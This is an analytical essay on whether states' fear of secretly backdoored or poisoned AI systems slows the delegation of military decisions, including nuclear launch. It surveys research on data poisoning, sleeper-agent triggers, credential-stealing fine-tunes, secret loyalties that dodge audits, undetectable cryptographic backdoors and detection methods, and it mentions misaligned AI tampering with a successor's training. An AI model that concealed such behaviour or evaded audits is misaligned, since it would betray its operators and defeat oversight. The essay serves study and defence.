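# Could fear of hidden compromise slow states from delegating war decisions to AI?

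## What would it mean to hand war decisions to AI, and what is a hidden compromise?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for a growing share of the work that leads up to an attack, such as sorting surveillance footage, proposing targets and steering drones. Some are moving towards delegation, which means letting a machine make a decision that a human used to make, or letting it act unless a human stops it. A state that delegates has to trust the machine, but in war it has an unusual reason for doubt, because an enemy would gain a great deal by altering the system beforehand without the owner's knowledge. A supplier or a disloyal employee might also be able to introduce such a hidden compromise. The question is whether fear of one makes states hold back from delegating.

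The question matters because diplomacy has not slowed the race. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that world military spending on AI doubled to $9.2 billion between 2022 and 2023 and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Two months later, Pentagon officials were working to near-term deadlines for setting it up (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on a definition, although about 30 countries want a ban (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). If fear of tampering restrained every side, the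 race could slow without a treaty, because each government would be holding back to protect itself.

### The steps of delegation

How much a state needs to trust an AI system depends on what it hands over. It hands over least with a decision support system, which ranks targets or options but leaves the formal choice to a human. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, used image-recognition networks to find and classify possible targets in battlefield data. Mishra and colleagues describe how Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems use satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage for a similar purpose. US and Israeli forces also sorted targets with AI in the 2026 war with Iran. This is not strictly delegation, but it can come close in practice. People tend to defer to a machine's output even when it is wrong (automation bias), and an officer who approves hundreds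 of suggestions a day may exercise very little judgment over each one.

The usual categories for weapons themselves come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, and depend on what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon, with a "human in the loop", attacks only targets an operator has selected. A weapon with a "human on the loop" attacks by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, fits either description. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Anduril has marketed it as an on-the-loop system that can carry out a whole mission under supervision. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that operators make the final decision on each attack, so in the field the drone attacks only after approval.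 Switching from in the loop to on the loop may therefore take only new orders and a changed setting. Where software enforces the approval step, someone could also tamper with that software.

A fully autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets alone once someone has activated it. Israel's Harpy has been able to do this since the early 1990s, but only against enemy radar emitters. In February 2025, Russia deployed a more ambitious drone, the V2U, which reportedly uses AI to find, select and strike targets without any link to an operator. However, *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish, though Russia has come closest. American policy does not forbid such weapons, but it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and reviews by senior officials before development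 and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in an urgent military need.

Some military software coordinates many weapons rather than controlling a single one. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and coordinates them through Delta, a battle-management system that gives units a shared picture of the front and keeps drones out of one another's way. A commander still decides whether to attack. The company Scale AI has described a further step, "agentic warfare", in which AI systems would plan, test and execute multi-step actions. Delegating a campaign would mean letting such software choose what to strike, in what order and with which forces. No government has announced that it has done so. Tampering would matter far more at this level, because altered campaign software could misdirect everything the state has in the field, while altered software in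 one type of drone would spoil only that drone's attacks.

The last step is handing AI the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Its nearest precedent is the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand", a system for retaliating even if a first strike had killed the leadership. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to initiate a launch, and the US Congress called for a human in the loop in its 2025 defence act (AI Frontiers, *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, 2026).

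### Integrity, and what counts as a hidden compromise

Security engineers want a system to keep its secrets (confidentiality), stay running (availability), and be free from secret or improper alteration (integrity). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies these terms to AI. Stealing a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, breaches confidentiality. Flooding the data centre with traffic until it stops responding breaches availability, and planting concealed behaviour in the model breaches integrity. These breaches have very different consequences for a military owner. A stolen targeting model still works for the army that built it, though an enemy who studies it may learn to evade it. If a system stops running, the army finds out at once and can have people take over. If a system has been secretly altered, it keeps running and the army keeps relying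 on it.

A hidden compromise is a concealed change that makes a system serve someone other than its operator, at least in some situations. Banerjee and Aarne describe a drone that functions normally in testing but fails to engage any target carrying a certain visual marker. This is a backdoor, a concealed behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A secret loyalty, a concealed disposition to advance a particular party's interests, can operate without a trigger. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* stresses that operators, auditors and users do not know of it. The beneficiary could be a hostile state or an executive at the company that made the model. Plain degradation, which Banerjee and Aarne call sabotage, is easier to catch because routine performance tests tend to reveal it.

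Military systems also fail for many reasons other than hidden compromise. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists at the time, listed enemy cyber attack and infiltration alongside human error, malfunctions, coding mistakes and degraded communications. Grouping these causes makes sense for safety engineering, but they differ in how they bear on whether states would hold back from delegating war decisions to AI.

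In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, and after the second incident the military effectively took Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. Paul Scharre, who describes the case in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), considers the loss of trust even more damaging than the shootdowns. Distrust did lead to disuse here, but the cause was ordinary error, not enemy tampering. Nobody chooses when ordinary errors happen, so enough realistic trials give a fair idea of how often to expect them, whereas an attacker can choose the occasion and will try to pick one that the trials do not cover.

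Jamming disrupts the radio link from outside, and operators usually notice it. False inputs are harder to classify. Scharre warns that enemies can plant false data in the environment, like "cognitive land mines", without direct access to the AI system. Such tricks exploit a weakness that nobody inserted, so the system fails even though nobody has tampered with it.

An AI system might also come out of training with aims that its developers never intended. Scharre calls this a new kind of insider threat. To a commander it could look exactly like a planted loyalty, since in both cases the system behaves well in tests and differently in the field. The strategic difference is large, because no rival chose the unintended flaw and so none can count on it to take effect at a particular time. A rival that trains its models by similar methods may also have the same problem. The distinction is less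 clear when a misaligned AI is itself the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne include misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers, because a model with its own aims might tamper with the training of its successor.

### The always/never requirement

Any command system must act whenever someone with authority properly orders it to, and never otherwise. Nuclear planners have spelled this out most fully. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* standards require that a weapon always detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and never in any other environment or for any other reason.

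Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, describe how measures that keep weapons usable after a surprise attack tend to make unauthorised use easier, while measures that prevent unauthorised use tend to make weapons harder to use after such an attack. Their main case is pre-delegation, authority to use weapons given in advance to lower commanders (or, in principle, to a machine) in case leaders cannot be reached. From Eisenhower's presidency to Ford's, up to seven senior American commanders held such authority over nuclear weapons. A commander who may launch when leaders cannot be reached must have everything that a valid order requires, and could therefore make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone further down the chain of command. The arrangement is tolerable, in Feaver and Geers's words, only if commanders "operate with complete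 integrity". If an AI system replaced the commander, somebody would have to vouch for the integrity of the software instead. Arceneaux adds that states that delegate early in a crisis endanger strategic stability, the situation in which no side feels pressed to strike first.

A hidden compromise can break either demand. The drone that spares marked targets violates "always", as would a command network that silently dropped a launch order. A weapon that turns on its own side when it receives a certain signal violates "never". An "always" failure can go unnoticed for years, because nobody gives the real order until there is a war. Guarding against one failure can also make the other more likely. A remote shut-off protects against unwanted attacks, but an enemy who gains control of it can disable the force.

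Nuclear safety engineers must keep the chance of a premature detonation, before the arming signals arrive, to no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime under normal conditions and one in a million in an accident. They can aim at such numbers partly because they are designing against dangers like lightning, fire and impact. The electrical lock inside a warhead opens only to a coded pattern of pulses that no natural source is likely to produce, and a person has to enter the code that signals human intent because the weapon does not store it. These odds don't cover an enemy who has learned the code. Nobody can offer a comparable figure for the chance that someone has planted a backdoor in an AI model.

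### The restraint argument

The argument that fear of compromise slows delegation has five premises:

1. A state cannot rule out that someone has secretly compromised an AI system it might use.
2. Its leaders believe this.
3. The expected harm from a compromise exceeds the military gain from delegating.
4. The leaders therefore hold back.
5. Rival states reason the same way.

Fear of hidden compromise could slow the delegation of some war decisions but not others. A government might accept a risk in target ranking that it would never accept in nuclear launch.

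Premise 1 is a technical claim. It would be false if inspectors could reliably find backdoors even when the makers knew the inspectors' methods, and it gains support each time planted behaviour survives an inspection. A shortage of publicly known attacks is weak evidence either way. Banerjee notes in a separate essay that victims are reluctant to publicise a compromise and attackers have no reason to reveal one, so the most successful operations never become public.

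Evidence of what leaders believe has to come from doctrine, testimony, war games and how much they spend on checking. General unease about military AI is poor evidence for premise 2, because commentators can dislike the idea for many reasons and few of them hold military command. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes a search that found several hundred works on the subject since 2022. Excluding the US military's own views, they were mostly negative about AI in nuclear weapons systems.

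Premise 3 needs at least rough estimates of how likely a compromise is, how much damage it would do at the worst moment, and how much speed or mass a state gives up by keeping people in charge. If forces that wait for human approval kept losing to forces that do not, that would count heavily against the premise. Proof that a single flaw can disable a whole fleet at once would support it.

Restraint alone does not establish premise 4, because states may hold back for reasons other than fear of compromise. AI Frontiers attributes the absence of AI from nuclear launch decisions partly to the risk that opponents could manipulate its inputs, but also to the lack of any data on fighting nuclear wars, to law, and to leaders' unwillingness to give up the most important decision of their lives. Scharre, writing for CNAS, attributes slow adoption in general to rigid bureaucracies, slow procurement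 and military cultures that resist change. Better evidence would be a decision in which officials gave suspected tampering as their reason. The next best would be a military that delegates less to the systems whose origins it trusts least, even though the same laws and procurement office apply to all of them. A military that suspects tampering and fields the system anyway would be evidence against the premise.

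Premise 5 depends mainly on Russia and China, and fear of compromise competes with fear of falling behind. The Congressional Research Service reports that American officials have said competitors may compel the United States to develop autonomous weapons, and CSIS argues that the country cannot learn as fast as Russia by deliberating. A government that thinks this way could worry about tampering and still delegate once it saw a rival do so. Evidence for the premise would have to include Russian or Chinese programmes that slowed because of doubts about their systems' integrity, and some sign that planners in Washington had noticed.

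## How could a military AI system be secretly compromised, and could its owner find out?

Armed forces usually start with a general model trained by a company. Someone then adapts it with specialised data, a contractor connects it to sensors and weapons, and a military unit deploys it. Someone could tamper with the system at any of these steps, and the owner's chances of finding out depend a good deal on who did it.

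### Poisoned training data

The easiest way for an outsider to compromise a model is data poisoning, which means planting material in its training data so that the model misbehaves. Large language models learn from text gathered across the public web, where anyone can publish. Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of that text, which would make poisoning harder as training sets grew.

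Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing an ordinary passage, a trigger phrase and a stretch of gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

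Producing gibberish is a crude effect, and 13 billion parameters is small next to today's leading models. The team also taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German on a trigger. When they continued training it on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, for reasons they could not fully explain. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers turn a raw model into a usable assistant. The trigger then made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. A bigger training set therefore offers little protection. The experiments are weaker evidence that an attacker could plant a militarily useful backdoor in a model whose developers filter their data and keep training after the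 poisoning.

At least one outsider has done something similar to a commercial model. Banerjee and Aarne recount that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne still consider poisoning from outside unreliable, because the attacker cannot know whether the text will get through the developer's filters or have the intended effect.

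Armed forces also use smaller, specialised models, which may be easier targets. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) point out that well-labelled data are scarce, so a military may resort to open datasets. An attacker could upload a poisoned dataset to a popular hosting site, or bribe the firm that labels the data. The team, led from Norway's defence research establishment, studied a model that detects intruders on a computer network. Poisoned training data can teach such a model to treat traffic as harmless whenever one technical field in the traffic data holds a particular value.

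### People with access to training

An insider at the developer can poison a model more easily than an outsider can. Fine-tuning data mostly come from private sources, and Banerjee and Aarne note that someone with internal access can study the filters and write poison that passes them. They suspect that companies vet this data less carefully than data from the web. Even careful vetting may miss the poison. They cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. With inductive backdoors, neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour need appear in the training data, because the model arrives at both by generalising. Banerjee and Aarne single out senior executives as a risk, since they can often override security controls and give a business reason for unusual access.

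The best-known demonstration of a hidden compromise dates from 2024. Anthropic trained "sleeper agent" models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when the year was 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this behaviour. Training directly against it sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the problem.

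Researchers have since produced triggers that are much harder to guess than a year. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is the person speaking. The paper also cites work in which the trigger is a set of fragments scattered across a conversation, and a 2026 experiment in which the trigger is fine-tuning. A military that bought a model of this last kind would pass it as clean, then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning it on its own data.

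### Storage, adaptation and the field

After training, an attacker can tamper with the stored weights. Crude changes are detectable, since weights set to zero are easy to see and random noise makes the model perform worse than the copies its developer saved during training. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a swap, in which the attacker trains a compromised version elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one. The defence is a checksum, a short number computed from a file, which changes if anything in the file changes. If the developer signs the checksum, the buyer can confirm that it has received the same file, but not that the file was clean when the developer signed it.

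The checksum also stops matching when anyone legitimately changes the model, for instance by fine-tuning it or compressing it to run on a small computer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists the people who make these changes among those who could insert a backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) shows how fine-tuning can do this. It trains an openly available agent, an AI system that can act through software tools, on pairs of almost identical conversations. In each pair, one conversation has a 2026 date and an extra action that sends out login credentials. The resulting agent steals credentials only when the date is in 2026, but it gives the user the same answer whatever the date, so reading its answers alone would not reveal the theft.

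A contractor who integrates the model into a larger system can do harm without changing the weights. The surrounding software supplies the model with instructions, memory, documents and tools, and Matsuoka points out that a conditional instruction hidden in any of these can produce the same behaviour as a backdoor in the weights. Replacing the model would not remove the hidden instruction. But the surrounding software also limits the damage. An agent without permission to delete files cannot delete them, and a model on an isolated network cannot contact whoever compromised it.

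In the field, the attacker's main problem is delivering the trigger. Anyone can type a trigger phrase into a public chatbot, but a drone has to receive the trigger through a sensor, perhaps as a marking on a vehicle, or through an update or message that it reads. A marking used to protect a whole army's vehicles would soon attract attention. A trigger based on a date or location needs no delivery, so it may suit an attacker better, though it gives less control over timing.

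### Loyalties, and what remains conjecture

A secret loyalty could be more flexible than a fixed trigger, which requires the attacker to foresee the circumstances in which it should activate. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built what they describe as the first models with narrow secret loyalties. They fine-tuned three sizes of the open Qwen-2.5 model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, on about 60,000 artificial conversations. The models learned to encourage violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views and acting on them would help one particular politician. Other conversations taught the models to refuse when the user did not hold such views or a different politician would benefit.

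In fresh test conversations, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time under the right conditions. It appeared in at most one in 40 conversations where the user's views did not fit, and at most one in 100 where the politician was someone else. When Lamerton and Roger instead trained a 7-billion-parameter model to respond to a fixed phrase, it did so every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. An attacker therefore needs much more data to train a loyalty that depends on the situation, and the result is less reliable. The loyalty also appeared less often when an automated auditing agent ran the conversations, though Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker with better data could close that gap.

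These experiments show that the parts of an attack work when researchers set them up deliberately. Matsuoka, who grades the published evidence for each step of an attack, finds laboratory demonstrations of backdoors in weights, memory and surrounding software, often with high success rates. Some related events, such as the spread of malicious software packages, have happened outside the laboratory. But in evidence up to 5 August 2026, Matsuoka found no public case of the whole sequence, in which someone plants a dormant compromise across many systems and a trigger later sets off destruction. The drone that spares marked vehicles is also hypothetical, though Banerjee and Aarne consider such backdoors already feasible.

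Broader loyalties are more speculative. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a model that would look for chances to serve its hidden principal in any situation and choose its own methods. They thought existing models were not capable enough but might be soon. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* also describes a scenario in which a loyal system that helps develop AI passes its loyalty on to its successors. The nearest real case may have been an accident. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was xAI's Grok 4, which was looking up Elon Musk's statements in July 2025. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and called it unintended.

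### Records, behavioural tests and red teams

An owner can start checking a system with its provenance records, which show what data went into the model, where the data came from and who handled them. If the data are available, an AI monitor can read them. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate 100 random training conversations from each of several mixtures on a five-point scale of concern. Five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned when 12.5% of the mixture was poison, and one of three when 3.1% was. These counts are small, but finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation.

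Inspecting a random sample of 100 training documents would almost certainly have turned up no poison in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Inspection also fails when the poison looks innocent, as in Phantom Transfer. Buyers of commercial models often cannot see the training data.

Behavioural tests require only that the owner can question the model, but they did badly against the loyal models. Lamerton and Roger tried five techniques, including asking the model outright and writing the first words of its answer for it, with 30 attempts per technique on each model. No attempt detected the loyalty when the auditors knew only that there might be one, or when they knew the conditions that activated it. Once they knew which politician stood to benefit, the most successful technique detected the loyalty in 17% of attempts on one model. An automated auditing agent could not reliably tell loyal models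 from ordinary ones until it knew both the politician and the conditions. It then elicited the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits, but one model that nobody had tampered with also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits.

A military has an advantage over these auditors because it can usually guess which governments would want its systems to misbehave. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI* describes a small test in which direct questions revealed nothing. But when the testers gave the model the same problems about two companies, it held one to strict standards and made excuses for the other. An air force could similarly show a targeting model scenes that differ only in which country's aircraft appear. This might expose a general bias towards one side, but it would miss a backdoor triggered by a particular marking unless the testers happened to include that marking.

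Independent red teams, who play the attacker or look for faults without knowing where they are, can combine several methods. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an automated agent audited five models at Anthropic. The audit identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two benign models. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal themselves, and a real attacker would certainly try to do so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has since provided 56 models with implanted behaviours, including hidden loyalties, which the models do not disclose when asked. Auditors can use these models to compare their tools.

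Tools that work on such practice models may not work on a model an enemy has compromised. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), how easily tools can read a hidden behaviour depends strongly on the training method used to create it. An enemy will choose its own method and presumably test it against the published tools first. Banerjee and Aarne recommend more realistic practice, in which US intelligence agencies would attack developers' infrastructure and private security firms would try to poison leading models.

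### Inspecting the model's internals

The most systematic attempt to find backdoors by inspecting models is TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. IARPA aimed it at buyers who receive a finished model and cannot see how the supplier trained it. Test teams gave competing research groups batches of clean and compromised models, and held others back so that nobody could tune a detector to them.

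*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detecting trojans. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it. It is fast, but the oddities become harder to find as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards from bad behaviour to an input that would cause it. It needs far more computing but was arguably more successful, especially in the later rounds with larger models.

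TrojAI scored detectors by how often they would rank a compromised model as more suspicious than a clean one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a 2024 round on language models, the four best detectors scored 1, but all the backdoors in that round worked more than 95% of the time. When the test teams tried the same detectors on a dozen models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly 0.5. In an earlier round on models that answer questions about a text, less reliable backdoors lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. An attacker might still accept an unreliable backdoor, because a trigger that will reach thousands of drones, or the same drone many times, does not have to work every time.

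False alarms were a persistent problem. A model can learn a wrong shortcut on its own, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans. They can set off a detector even though nobody has tampered with the model, and an enemy who discovers one can exploit it much like a planted backdoor. Detectors also performed poorly when the test teams changed how they trained the models. The programme did not cover models above seven billion parameters, advanced reasoning models or agents, which make up much of what armed forces are now buying.

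Newer methods have done better, mostly in small tests. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes. It works partly by getting a model to repeat fragments of the data used to poison it. Matsuoka reports that it found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, though 13 are too few to rule out a true false-alarm rate of one in five. When the scanner was run on another backdoored model, according to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 samples gave any hint of the backdoor.

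That paper proposes a different method, which searches for phrases related to the trigger. The method ranked phrases about deployment highest when tested on a copy of the 2024 sleeper agents whose trigger was a tag containing the word "deployment". None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but they would have helped an investigator narrow the search.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) tests a method that looks for backdoors in how fine-tuning has changed a model's weights. The paper reports that the method flagged every backdoor in the study. In one check it also flagged two of six clean models, because the researchers had trained those two more slowly. A correction removed the false alarms and kept all the detections. But the margin between backdoored and clean models was smaller in other model families, and the threshold for one family was based on a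 single clean model. A military inspector would face similar problems if a supplier did not reveal how it trained a model or provide clean ones for comparison.

Inspection is much easier for someone who already has examples of the trigger. Reese and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. The probes averaged 0.935 on a scale like the one above. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports nearly perfect separation in models of one and eight billion parameters. However, the internal features that responded to the trigger did not necessarily control the model's behaviour, so switching them off might leave the backdoor working. Høyheim and colleagues' method finds and removes backdoors in their intrusion detector. It also needs data that contain the trigger, though 1% of the samples was enough.

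### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better tools may improve these rates, but there is a mathematical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that whoever trains a model can, in certain settings, plant a backdoor that no practical test will reveal. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that decides on loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

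One version of the proof covers any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories, but assumes that the owner can only enter inputs and see outputs. It relies on digital signatures, which are also used to prove that software updates are genuine. The company adds a check to the model so that if certain details of an input form a valid signature for the rest of it, the model gives whatever answer the company wants. Only someone with the key can produce a valid signature. To find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, the owner would have to forge a signature, and the proof assumes that nobody can do this in a reasonable time. An owner who looked inside the model might notice the added check.

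The other version holds even if the owner can read all the weights and training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure uses. The numbers still look random to everyone else, because telling them apart from truly random ones would mean solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers assume to be intractable. This result is much narrower than the one about signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for a training method called random Fourier features and, under a different assumption, for networks with a single hidden layer. They did not prove it for the deep networks in drones or language models, though they saw it as evidence that the problem could be general.

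In both versions the attacker controls the training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an outsider who can only poison the data is in a weaker position. When an attacker poisons data by labelling examples, those examples have to teach the model which inputs count as triggers. If the model can learn this rule from them, a defender with equally many examples can run the same training and learn it too. The model cannot learn a rule that is as hard to learn as a cryptographic key, so a backdoor that relies on one never works. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters were consistent with this.

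However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which in practice come from red teams or from studying a past attack. The proof also covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. And it does not apply to an attacker who writes a secret directly into the weights, as other researchers did in 2024. A state therefore has more reason to fear a hostile developer, or a spy on the training team, than a stranger who plants text on the web.

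More training is not a dependable way to make a hidden backdoor harmless, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that backdoors of the signature kind can survive it. They suggest that the owner could supply the random numbers used in training and demand proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. That would suit a military that only rents computing power, but not one that pays a supplier to design the training. Adding noise to each input can also disrupt a trigger if the owner knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are, but an attacker who knows about the noise can plan around it.

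*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a more reliable way to get correct answers from a model that may have a backdoor, for some problems whose answers have a known mathematical structure. The simplest case is a linear rule f, for which f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) whatever r is. Suppose the owner wants the answer for an input x that may contain a trigger. The owner picks r at random, runs the model on x + r and on r instead of on x, and subtracts the second output from the first. Each of those two inputs is random when taken separately, so the attacker's choice of x has no influence on it. If the model is right about nearly all random inputs, the subtraction nearly always gives the right answer for x. The owner does not need to see inside the model or know whether it has a backdoor. But no known formula of this kind determines whether a vehicle is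 hostile, so an army cannot simply apply the method to target recognition.

### What a clean test is worth

If an army runs every available check on a targeting model and finds nothing, it can be confident that the file is the one its supplier signed and that the model works on ordinary inputs. The model is also fairly unlikely to contain a reliable, fixed-trigger backdoor of the kinds researchers have practised detecting, at least if the detectors have a track record on models of that size and type.

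The army cannot conclude that the supplier's own staff did not tamper with the model, since they had the most freedom to design something that the published methods miss. The result also doesn't carry over to the next version, because each update or round of fine-tuning produces a different model. Matsuoka warns that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify how it will behave with other tools and permissions. The army would have to test the whole system as it will use it, and repeat the tests after every change.

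An army could test how well its inspectors find backdoors by having a red team plant some in copies of the model and counting how many the inspectors catch. The detection rate would be more useful than one from a research paper because it would come from the army's own system, but it would apply only to the red team's backdoors, which may differ from an adversary's. How much finding no backdoor should reassure the army also depends on how likely a compromise seemed before the inspection.

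When a model fails a test for backdoors, the test may have detected only a shortcut the model learned naturally. Reese and colleagues regard completely removing a backdoor as an unsolved problem, so a cautious army would have to discard the model even though it might be fine. It would then need a replacement it had better reason to trust. Training its own model on its own data would rule out sabotage by a supplier, but its own staff could still plant a backdoor.

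## When does the risk of compromise outweigh the gain from delegating?

No inspection can make a state certain that a system is clean, so the state has to decide how much doubt it can accept. A simple calculation gives a rough answer. Let g be the military gain from delegating to a clean system, L the loss if the system is compromised, and p the chance that it is. Keeping people in charge counts as zero. Delegating then brings g with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p, so on average it is worth (1 − p)g − pL. That is positive when

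p < g / (g + L).

This threshold is the highest chance of compromise at which delegating is still worthwhile. Nobody has measured g or L for a real system, and the figures here are only illustrations.

| Decision handed over | g | L | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tactical drone's attacks | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Command of a whole theatre of war | 10 | 1,000 | about 1% |
| Nuclear launch | 10 | 100,000 | about 0.01% |

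L is far higher for theatre command because compromised software there could misdirect a whole army. A state with the same 5% doubt about each system would therefore find the drone worth using, but not the other two. Premise 3 of the restraint argument, that the expected harm exceeds the gain, can be true of high command without being true of drones.

The gain also differs between states. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that how tempted a state is by risky nuclear automation depends mainly on its confidence in its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. North Korea or Pakistan might therefore find automation more tempting than the United States. If fear of losing its arsenal in a first strike raised a state's g from 10 to 1,000, its threshold for delegating nuclear launch would rise from 0.01% to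 about 1%.

A state can reduce L by giving the system less authority. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) gives the example of AI agents that defend a network and can disconnect or wipe machines. An attacker who can manipulate these agents may be able to make them do the damage instead of doing it directly. Removing the agents' power to wipe machines would limit that damage, but it would also reduce the gain from delegating.

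### What a passed inspection is worth

Suppose 5% of systems of a certain type are compromised, and an inspection catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. (Real detection rates range from nearly perfect to no better than guessing, depending on the backdoor.) Out of 1,000 systems, 50 are compromised, and the inspection catches 40 and misses 10. Of the 950 clean systems, 855 pass and 95 fail. So 10 of the 865 systems that pass, or about 1.2%, are compromised.

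That is far below the drone's 20% threshold but slightly above the 1% for theatre command. The theatre system would pass if the inspection caught 83% of compromised systems, or if the starting figure were 4% compromised instead of 5%. Since nobody knows the true starting figure, two competent staffs could inspect the same system, get the same result and reach opposite decisions. Such small changes would not be enough for nuclear launch, where the inspection would have to catch more than 99.8% of compromised systems.

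Of the 135 systems that fail, only 40 are compromised, so most of those the army discards would be clean.

A second inspection could help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Only two of the ten compromised systems would slip through again, and the chance of compromise among systems that passed twice would be about 0.26%. Five such inspections would meet even the nuclear threshold, though they would also reject about 40% of clean systems. But the other detectors may miss a backdoor for the same reason the first one did, and then the extra passes are little evidence that a system is clean. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes this point about layers of AI safety techniques, and recommends that researchers often favour a technique that fails in different circumstances from the rest over a more reliable one that fails in the same circumstances.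 The problem is worse when AI does the inspecting. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that a model that tends to write a certain flaw into software also tends to overlook that flaw when defending or testing the software.

### One flaw in a thousand drones

The drone's 20% threshold assumes that drones fail independently. If an army has 1,000 drones and each has an independent 5% chance of a fault, it will lose about 50 of them, and rarely fewer than 30 or more than 70. Commanders can allow for that by sending a few extra. But suppose all 1,000 run the same model, and there is a 5% chance that the model contains a backdoor. The average loss is still 50 drones, but the army now has a 95% chance of losing none and a 5% chance of losing all of them. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many units fail at once because they share a flaw.

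If the losses simply added up, the fleet would have a g of 1,000 and an L of 4,000, and the threshold would still be 20%. But an army that loses every drone in the same hour may also lose the battle. If that raised L to 100,000, the threshold would fall to about 1%, the same as for theatre command. A model with a 1.2% chance of compromise would then be too risky for the whole fleet, even though it would be acceptable in one drone and each drone's decisions are minor.

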